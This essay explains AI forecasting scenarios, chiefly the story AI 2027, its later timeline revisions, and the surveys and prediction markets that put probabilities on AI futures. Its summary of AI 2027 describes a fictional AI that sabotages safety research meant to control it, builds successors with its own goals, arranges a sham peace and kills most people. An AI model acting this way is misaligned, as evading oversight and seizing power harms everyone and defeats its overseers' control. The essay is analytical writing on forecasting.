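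## What does a single detailed scenario offer, and what did AI 2027 show?

A story as detailed as the ministry's ten-step one about claims clerks will almost certainly not come true as written. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI, still writes such stories. He thinks working through one future year by year teaches people things they would miss if they only named several worlds or gave probabilities for separate events. Readers can partly check his two best-known stories, because both make dated claims and some of the dates have passed.

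### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published a blog post predicting the years through 2026. He guessed what the next year would plausibly bring, treated the guess as if it had happened, and guessed the following year from there. Collier (2026) went through how the predictions turned out with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

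He had expected excitement about AI to grow through 2023, with enough revenue to recoup training costs of more than $100 million, and the United States and China to fight over chips. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of models that call on one another and review one another's answers. Developers now build systems much like these, called agent frameworks.

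Kokotajlo wrote that the American chip restrictions would come in 2024, but they came in 2022, and he expected new chip factories too soon. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they trained them on coding, maths and web research. His largest error was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would divide Americans so deeply that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would use separate technology. He says he was probably wrong about this, though he adds that outsiders can't measure how much bots affect opinion.

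Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 post, then lists exceptions. That is too generous, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped with Kokotajlo's next scenario. People also reread the post because it did well, and rarely return to the 2021 essays that failed. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was lucky with the exact years. Still, several of his guesses were specific, and few people were making them in 2021. Hardly any of Tetlock's experts beat chance on questions five years ahead, so even one partial success deserves some attention.

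Kokotajlo sees writing a whole story as a supplement to ordinary forecasting, and he gave Collier several reasons for doing it. Writing the story can show that a future that sounds absurd in summary consists of reasonable steps, or that one that sounds sensible has a plot hole the writer cannot fix. People who argue about a "fast" or "slow" take-off often mean different things by those words, and they can find this out by comparing stories. Writing also raises new questions. Kokotajlo asked what chatbots would come to believe about themselves only because his story had reached the years when millions of people would be talking to them.

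### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who wrote the first draft in early 2024, told Filan in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted a story as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

Choosing the most likely event at every step does not produce such a story. Suppose each month has a 3 per cent chance of an extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will describe three years without one, but the chance of 36 such months in a row is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, although critics would have seized on any particular one.

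In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and gradually speed up AI research. By early 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has almost automated coding, and China steals its best model. AI systems then design better AI systems, which design still better ones. AI 2027 calls this an *intelligence explosion*, and it leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

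The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, and the AI builds successors that share its goals. Robots build more robots, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control. A small group of technology owners and American officials then holds most of the power.

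The team thought the first ending more likely. They added the second partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were, and partly to learn what success would require. They also tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. This is the best example of what writers can learn from working out a story in detail, because the team could have listed "long pause, good outcome" in a table of named worlds without noticing that they didn't know how to get there.

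The website also has separate forecasts of computing power, security, the AI's goals, the date of the first superhuman coder and how fast AI progresses after that. The team did much of the work on computing power early and used the results in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one, which Lifland gives perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. The timing forecasts came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they served mainly to explain the team's reasoning and did little to change the plot.

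About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, called it a work of fiction.

### The likeliest year and the middle year

A forecaster unsure when something will happen can summarise the forecast with the *mode*, the most likely year, or the *median*, the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent. The two differ when the distribution is skewed, as it usually is for new technology. For example, AI could automate coding decades later than expected, but not earlier than today. Here is an invented forecast and the same person's later revision.

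| Year of automation | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 4% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 29% |
| Revised forecast | 1% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 36% |

In the first forecast, the most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50 per cent until 2030 (the median). The revision moves the median to 2031 and leaves the mode at 2027. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will write that the forecaster added four years, although the median moved by only one.

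When the team started writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, according to an Astral Codex Ten post that day, and other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that about one future in five would move at least that quickly.

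In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the team's new forecasts had later dates, and outlets in other countries repeated the story. According to the headline of a Croatian version, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then changed his mind, although even in the worst ending of *AI 2027* people are alive until 2030. The title of the Romanian version, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, means that the end is coming later and AI will not destroy the world soon. Both articles compare 2027 with the new forecasts of the early 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Both also mention that 2027 had only been the most likely year, but few people would have guessed that from the headlines.

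The team had anticipated the confusion. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a longer clarification, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

Reporters made a mistake, but the team made it easy by using a year as the title. Few readers will look for a median in a supplement when the title seems to give the forecast. The mode was also an awkward choice because it reveals little about the rest of the distribution. In the invented forecast, the most likely year has only a 16 per cent chance.

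### The curve behind the date

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was a model that extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In one heavily weighted version of the model, each doubling of task length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete first doubles in five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the tasks about a thousand times longer, take 33 months in total. Twenty take 44 months, and an infinite number take 50. So for a result ten doublings away, the predicted date would be only 11 months later if today's AI could handle only tasks a thousandth as long. With a steady doubling time of five months, it would be 50 months later.

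titotal objected that a model like this hardly uses the evidence about what AI can do now, because the assumed curve decides the answer. The historical data did not clearly support the curve either, and a graph the team had shared did not match its own model. The team later acknowledged that the graph was wrong. They defended the general idea of speeding up on the grounds that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, has no finite limit on task length. A steady doubling time would never get it there.

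That is a reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but not 10 per cent per doubling starting now. By August 2026 the team largely agreed that the method was weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that people strongly disagree about the curve, that different curves lead to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knows what task length would amount to automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles, so going from 1.5 to 2 times normal speed counts as one doubling, and going from 2 to 3 times counts as another.

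The critique weakens the supplement more than the story, because the team chose 2027 before they finished the timing forecasts. But that is a problem too, because the year rested mainly on the judgement of Kokotajlo and his colleagues, while the website gave the impression that it came from a model.

### Scoring the story against 2025

The AI Futures Project wanted AI 2027 to make claims that could be proved wrong, and early in 2026 it graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025.

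| Claim | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each number, the team estimated how fast the world was moving compared with AI 2027, and the overall pace was about 65 per cent of the scenario's. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the speed, it would take about 50 months, until mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the end of the take-off to mid-2030.

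The 65 per cent depends on how the team combined the results. Seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power, so the team reasonably averaged by category to stop it dominating. Because computing power was mostly on schedule, counting each prediction equally would have produced a better score, with a median of 84 per cent.

Uplift had one of the lowest scores, partly because the team overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025 when they wrote the story. A trial by METR later found that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. The team's estimate for late 2025 is therefore about the same as their original estimate for early 2025, which looks like no progress even though they think uplift rose during the year. They gave this explanation on the AI Futures Project's blog and again in reply to an outside assessment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI.

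The team judged most of the non-numerical claims to be on schedule, but it is easier to judge such claims correct. One reader asked how claims about Agent-1, OpenBrain's late-2025 model, could be mostly correct when no real system could yet handle tasks as long as Agent-1 apparently could. Another pointed out that the team counted OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as a success, although both companies had described them as precautions. AI Futures Project also graded its long description of how developers train models as correct, while admitting that the description was already true when they wrote it.

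FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own, more sceptical estimates to *AI 2027*. Its staff found the story far-fetched in 2025, but its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists "scarily close" parallels with real events. In the story, OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code, and the company keeps a later model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model had gained exceptional hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements, and it gave access to only about 40 organisations.

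Another parallel is much looser. In the story, the government sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers", while in reality the Pentagon labelled all of Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a judge blocked the designation. A reader who looks for matches in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. China, which drives much of the plot, had visibly done little by then. Despite the alarming parallels, FutureSearch moved its median forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

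### Later, then sooner

The team changed its forecasts several times after publication and changed which milestone it reported. One milestone, the *Automated Coder*, arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, arrives when the company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team in the world without AI.

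| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's timelines grew longer during 2025, partly because progress was slightly slower than the team had expected and partly because the team built a better model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the original model did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated.

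In April 2026 they reversed direction and shortened their timelines. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that METR's measure of task length seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than the 5.5 months they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. So roughly a third of his shift came from lowering the requirement rather than from measuring faster progress.

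The largest change came on 10 November. After investigating Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration this fast at only about 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much.

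The November figure doesn't mean that the whole scenario has caught up, because it covers one measure from one company, whereas the February grade covered many. The team also published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions.

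*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, offers evidence on the other side, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that on real research work, AI manages far shorter tasks than the *AI 2027* trajectory implies, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. But he has little data from Anthropic, the company METR investigated. Naam and METR could both be right if AI speeds up research a lot through many short tasks while people still handle the long ones. That would support METR's estimate of the present speed, but moving to research without people would be harder than the team's forecast assumes.

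Lifland's forecasts shifted by years within ten months, so a planner should not rely on the year in the title or on the revised date. The order of events is more useful. The labour ministry could learn from the scenario that AI may transform software companies well before insurers, and then watch software companies for an early sign.

### Does one vivid path crowd out the others?

Detail makes a story more persuasive without making it more likely, so a famous scenario can leave readers less aware of the alternatives than they were before. The two endings of *AI 2027* help only a little, because they share the same history until the committee votes, including China's theft, the hostile AI and the intelligence explosion in 2027. An official who reads both sees no world in which progress slows, AI is easy to control, or a third country matters.

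In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi welcomed the November forecasts but worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Meeting both conditions requires planning for at least two worlds, however well the first is written.

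The AI Futures Project accepts much of the objection. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls anchoring on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one. A story can't easily show which parts its writers believe strongly, since a line like "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" reads awkwardly in fiction. The project's remedies are footnotes, supplements, and more scenarios with different starting points. In January 2026 it published such a scenario, about several superhuman AIs competing for control. But these remedies work only for people who read them, and far more people know *AI 2027* than know its successors.

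### Testing a policy by writing its success

The same essay proposes a narrower use for detailed stories, called *scenario scrutiny*. Someone who recommends a policy tries to write a plausible future in which that policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. The team distinguishes this search for weaknesses in one plan from scenario planning, which explores many possibilities.

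Anyone who argues that America must beat China to AGI has to say, when writing a detailed scenario, what America does after it wins. If China starts a crash programme and catches up within a year, does Washington sabotage the programme, bargain with China or simply enjoy a year of growth? Someone who cannot answer does not yet have a plan. The team found a gap in its own work by writing out the details. It wanted America and China to agree to a pause, realised that existing technology would not let either country verify the other's compliance, and went back to add an emergency programme to develop verification technology.

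One of the team's examples concerns the labour ministry. Governments have often responded to automation with retraining, which the team thinks will fail if AI can do all knowledge work. The ministry could test this claim by writing a scenario in which its retraining scheme succeeds and clerks become electricians. For that to happen, robots would have to stay clumsy, there would have to be enough jobs for electricians, and wages would have to hold up as thousands of other people made the same move.

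But the team's verdict on a policy can depend on which scenario it chooses. Its verdict on retraining assumes very capable AI; if progress slows, the retraining works well. Its verdict on legal liability has the same weakness. The team argues that making AI developers pay for harm would change little in *AI 2027*, where the companies are racing and the AI is hostile, but admits that it might help if the main danger were criminals misusing AI.

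A success story is also an easy test to pass, as the team says. They compare it to asking a builder for blueprints, which can expose a bad bid but can't show that a bid is good. One reader also doubted the question about incentives, because leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. War games handle this better because real players can surprise the person who wrote the rules.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

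In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", which makes it a normative scenario. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario that assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when it benefits them. America and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips and to find the existing ones. The team thinks the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of these. The governments move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides inspect. Companies continue to train AI there, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at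 roughly the level of the best human experts, keep the expert-level systems in secure data centres, and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

According to the team, the plan cannot go much slower because treaties tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary equipment. Someone could also secretly use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, though the team calculates that reaching an intelligence explosion that way would take more than a decade.

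Critics could attack particular steps because the plan had so many. One reader objected that researchers would still be free to publish, so somebody might discover a method that needs hardly any computing power. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and said he was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible. Another reader asked how a secret method would help, since both governments would know it and could run it without telling each other. Much of this disagreement depends on the factual question of how far AI progress relies on enormous data centres. Others wanted tighter limits on chip supply and looser limits on research, or a halt of 25 years or longer. The team had briefly sketched a longer halt, called Plan S, which Kokotajlo said might even be better than Plan A.

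The rule that America behaves wisely is harder to defend. It lets the team examine whether the plan would work if a competent government adopted it, which is useful, but not what would happen if a government adopted half of it or abandoned it after an election. Alexander hopes people will use Plan A as a minimum standard for rival proposals, but a politician could fairly object that their own plan has to survive real elections.

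The timetable has also become harder to meet. The inspections depend on technology that would take one or two years to get ready, and the story assumed that superintelligence was about four years away. Four months later, the same team expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, possibly before that technology would be ready. The team now wants the companies to pause first and the governments to negotiate afterwards.

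## Should each world be given a probability?

A planner who has read both *AI 2027* and the British Slow Burn scenario will want to know how likely each future is. The Government Office for Science and CFG decline to say, and the AI Futures Project gives probabilities for dates but seldom for whole scenarios. Climate researchers have argued about such probabilities since 2001, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

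### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published the SRES set of 40 emissions scenarios and treated them all as equally sound. The following year it used these scenarios and climate models to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. It did not say which part of that range was most likely.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in a *Nature* commentary, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). Officials who weigh the damage from warming against the cost of preventing it need to know how likely the damage is. If experts withhold probabilities, Schneider argued, officials will supply their own, worse ones. An official might assume that every temperature in the range is equally likely, which gives a 52 per cent chance of warming above 3.5 °C. But the top of the range requires both very high emissions and a strong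 climate response. If emissions and climate response each had three equally likely levels and were independent, only one of the nine combinations would pair the two highest.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Future emissions depend on births, inventions and laws, which affect one another, and people may change course because of what scientists tell them. They feared that assigning probabilities would make expert opinion look more solid than it was.

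The argument that only repeatable events can be given probabilities is too strong. Nobody can rerun an election either, but researchers can score a forecaster over hundreds of different political events, as Tetlock did. A better argument is that the future depends on human choices. A government deciding on a climate policy can't use a probability of high emissions that already includes a guess about its decision. Experts could instead estimate the probability of high emissions under each policy, but they would still have to guess what every other government will do over a century, and the experts Tetlock studied did badly at forecasting five years ahead.

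Schneider was right about readers, though. The later RCPs had no probabilities either, and many people settled on the highest pathway and called it "business as usual".

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith extended the criticism of storylines. They argued that a few detailed stories make it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome, so people underestimate how uncertain the future is. They preferred to start from an outcome, such as a level of emissions, and look for different ways the world could reach it. This method could inflate probabilities, because Tetlock's experts rated an outcome as more likely when he split it into many routes. Planners who use it should list routes to low emissions as carefully as routes to high ones.

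AI planners now face the same gap that Schneider complained about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the OECD's four paths for 2030 and calls them all plausible, but that word could describe a path with a 5 per cent chance or one with a 50 per cent chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts expert views into three archetypes and advises decision-makers to test strategies against them without choosing the most likely one. That works until a strategy fails in one of them. The planner then has to decide how much to spend on protection, which depends partly on how likely that archetype is.

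### What a probability over worlds requires

Probabilities for a set of worlds should add up to 100 per cent, which makes sense only if exactly one of the worlds will occur. The worlds therefore must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future. Forecasters also need a date and an agreed way to decide which world has occurred, or those who favoured different worlds could all claim to have been right.

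Aaronson and Barak did not design their five worlds to be given probabilities, and the worlds meet none of the requirements. Aaronson and Barak admit that the worlds can overlap. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson suggested Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Futurama in 2050 could also become Paperclipalypse by 2090, so which world we are in depends on the date.

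The five worlds also don't cover every possible future. People betting on them have asked what happens if there are several godlike AIs and only some are benevolent, or if a world war stops AI development before it gets that far. Even human extinction could be classified in different ways. One reader of the original post cared little whether humans survived, as long as some kind of being went on to live joyfully, so he would draw the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse differently from Aaronson and Barak.

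A forecast on the five worlds therefore combines two guesses, one about what will happen and another about how somebody will classify it.

### What forecasters say about the five worlds

People have made such forecasts anyway. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, opened the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* in January 2024. Manifold has two markets on the same worlds, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?*. People there bet play money, and the price of an option serves as its probability.

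| | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold's "Which Scott Aaronson AI world", April 2025 | Manifold's "Which AI future", May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 30% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 10% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 43% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Participants | 230 | 73 | 69 |
| Date of decision | 2050 | 2150 | 2150 |
| Who decides on Manifold | – | Site moderators | The market's creator |

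By late 2025, 245 forecasters had answered the question on Metaculus. They gave Futurama about 30 per cent, AI-Dystopia about 25 and Singularia about 19, which left roughly 26 per cent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. The first Manifold market still put the probability of extinction at 7 per cent that December.

The two Manifold markets use the same five worlds and the same year, yet traders in one rated extinction four times as likely as traders in the other did. Moderators will settle the first market according to their opinions, while the creator of the second will choose the closest world, or a mixture, using the market's own prices as a guide. He calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. Traders in the second market are therefore partly betting on what other traders will think.

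But the small number of traders probably explains more of the gap than the rules do. In the second market, under the same rules, the chance of extinction was 22 per cent in September 2024 and 16 per cent in January 2025. It was 9 per cent when the market had 55 traders and 30 per cent when it had 69. No news about AI could justify such swings in a forecast for 2150, so a few people with strong opinions probably moved the price.

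Extinction is also a bad subject for a bet, because anyone who bets on it and is right won't be alive to collect. Someone who cared only about winning would give extinction no chance and divide its probability among the other worlds. On the July 2025 Metaculus figures, that would raise Futurama from 27 to 32 per cent. Most participants evidently don't do this, but the scoring doesn't reward them for honesty about extinction.

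Metaculus users gave a 16.5 per cent probability that AI would wipe out humanity by 2050, while traders in the first Manifold market gave 7 per cent for 2150. The probability for 2150 should be higher, because it includes any extinction before 2050. Either at least one group was wrong or the two groups were forecasting different events.

The number of options may also affect the forecasts. People with little information tend to spread their probabilities evenly over the options they see, and the Metaculus figures are all within nine points of an even 20 per cent. If Aaronson and Barak had described three kinds of extinction and one kind of survival, forecasters might well have given extinction a higher probability.

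These numbers show that people who enjoy forecasting AI do not confidently expect any one of the five worlds and do not dismiss any of them, which is a reason not to plan for only one. The numbers cannot support a choice that depends on whether the chance of extinction is 7 or 30 per cent. A regulator can learn little from them about AI-Dystopia, because that world's probability already includes a guess about how well regulators will do their job. They are also of little use to the labour ministry, whose budget ends in 2030.

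### Three speeds of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better forecasts, uses three scenarios that suit probabilities much better. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey in which the institute's researchers and several economists used the same scenarios.

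| What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Make rapid advances in solar cells in autonomous laboratories | Cut years of research to months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
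| Office work | Resolve most customer complaints | Manage complex business roles | Better than every paralegal, clerk and customer service agent |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | High-quality novels | Books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a human professional and at no more than the professional's 2025 cost, whether or not anyone uses it. Forecasters choose the scenario that best matches the world, so every outcome falls into exactly one. A complete halt in AI progress counts as slow, and superintelligence counts as rapid.

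The classes also avoid much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, at least for the labour ministry, which has almost no influence on how capable AI becomes. The objection applies more to the American government, which has more influence.

However, the institute made a mistake in its first survey. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then presented the average answers as probabilities of 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that an expected share of the vote is not the probability of winning. For example, a candidate expected to get 55 per cent of the vote may have an 80 per cent chance of winning.

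Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and moderate progress a 60 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of panellists to choose the scenario that happened and the rest to choose the other. The most likely vote for "rapid" is then 10 per cent, because moderate progress is more likely, but the average weighted by probability is 42 per cent. The expert could reasonably give either answer, and the institute could not work out the expert's 40 per cent probability from it. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, raised this problem, and the institute then reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

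The same post objected that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress, so the choice might lead people to expect more than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. METR's 12-hour estimate for software tasks has since strengthened the author's case. Forecasts for household robots support the critic, since Metaculus users did not expect robots that can do various chores until mid-2032. If AI in 2030 matches the rapid scenario at programming but falls short of the slow one at washing dishes, the panel will struggle to choose the best match, so the labour ministry would do better to ask about office work alone.

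### What economists expect in each world

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, respondents gave their own probabilities for the three scenarios. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Annual growth in 2045–2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 3.5% |
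| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 38% | 46% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 4.5% |

The groups agree closely on how fast AI will progress, but less closely on how rapid progress would affect the American economy. The economists' median forecasts for each path are as follows.

| Economists' forecasts for the United States | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No path assumed |
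|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

A planner can use probabilities to combine the columns. Weighting growth on each path by the probability economists assign to it gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5, or about 2.6 per cent. That is close to the 2.5 per cent they gave when asked directly, so their answers are reasonably consistent. But a planner who keeps only the combined figure will overlook the rapid world, where economists attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050 and are far less certain of all their forecasts. Their typical 80 per cent range for growth in that world is 1 to 7 per cent.

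Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the economy stems mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. The middle half of economists' forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from 50 to 60 per cent in the rapid world, but only from 57 to 61 per cent in the slow world. If this is right, the ministry would still have most of its uncertainty about jobs even with a perfect forecast of AI progress.

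But the finding depends on how broad the classes are. "Rapid" covers both an AI that just fits the description and one that far exceeds it, so two economists who imagine different systems will seem to disagree about economics. The scenarios also stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. If one economist expects AI to stall in 2031 and another expects it to keep improving, they will give different figures for 2050, and the calculation will count this too as a disagreement about the economy. Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economic effects is therefore probably about AI progress.

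The economists' view of retraining is encouraging for the ministry. About 72 per cent supported a programme that would give workers in threatened industries up to $25,000 a year for courses. They expected it to raise the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid world. But the AI Futures Project thinks retraining will fail if AI can do all knowledge work. Most of the evidence that led it to expect automated AI research in 2027 appeared after the survey ended, so the survey's 14 per cent probability of rapid progress may already be too low.

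The institute has since extended the scenarios to other risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1 per cent if progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. For losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. These differences are not due only to faster AI, because a world with rapid progress might also be one in which companies race each other and governments neglect the risks.

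Metaculus users had given extinction by 2050 a 16.5 per cent chance, though extinction is a narrower event than the one the experts considered. Part of the gap may come from who answered and part from how each site asked the question. The forum post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. One of the panel report's authors replied that this problem is particular to measuring very small probabilities. The forecasts of growth and jobs should therefore be more reliable than the forecasts of extinction.

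In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the institute also describes asking when the rapid scenario will arrive. This helps planners because a 14 per cent chance by 2030 could mean either that rapid progress is likely by 2033 or that it will probably never come.

### Questions that someone can score sooner

Nobody can score any of these probabilities before the end of 2030. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggest a way to deal with this. Planners first describe several contrasting futures, then work out what would happen early on the way to each and ask forecasters about those events. They use a cluster of questions for each future because a single answer reveals little.

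Suppose the labour ministry accepts the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress. It asks whether a large insurer will let AI settle most claims unsupervised by the end of 2027. Its staff put the chance at 30 per cent if the world is heading for rapid progress and 5 per cent otherwise. If an insurer does this by the deadline, the chance of rapid progress rises to 49 per cent, and if none does, it falls to 11 per cent.

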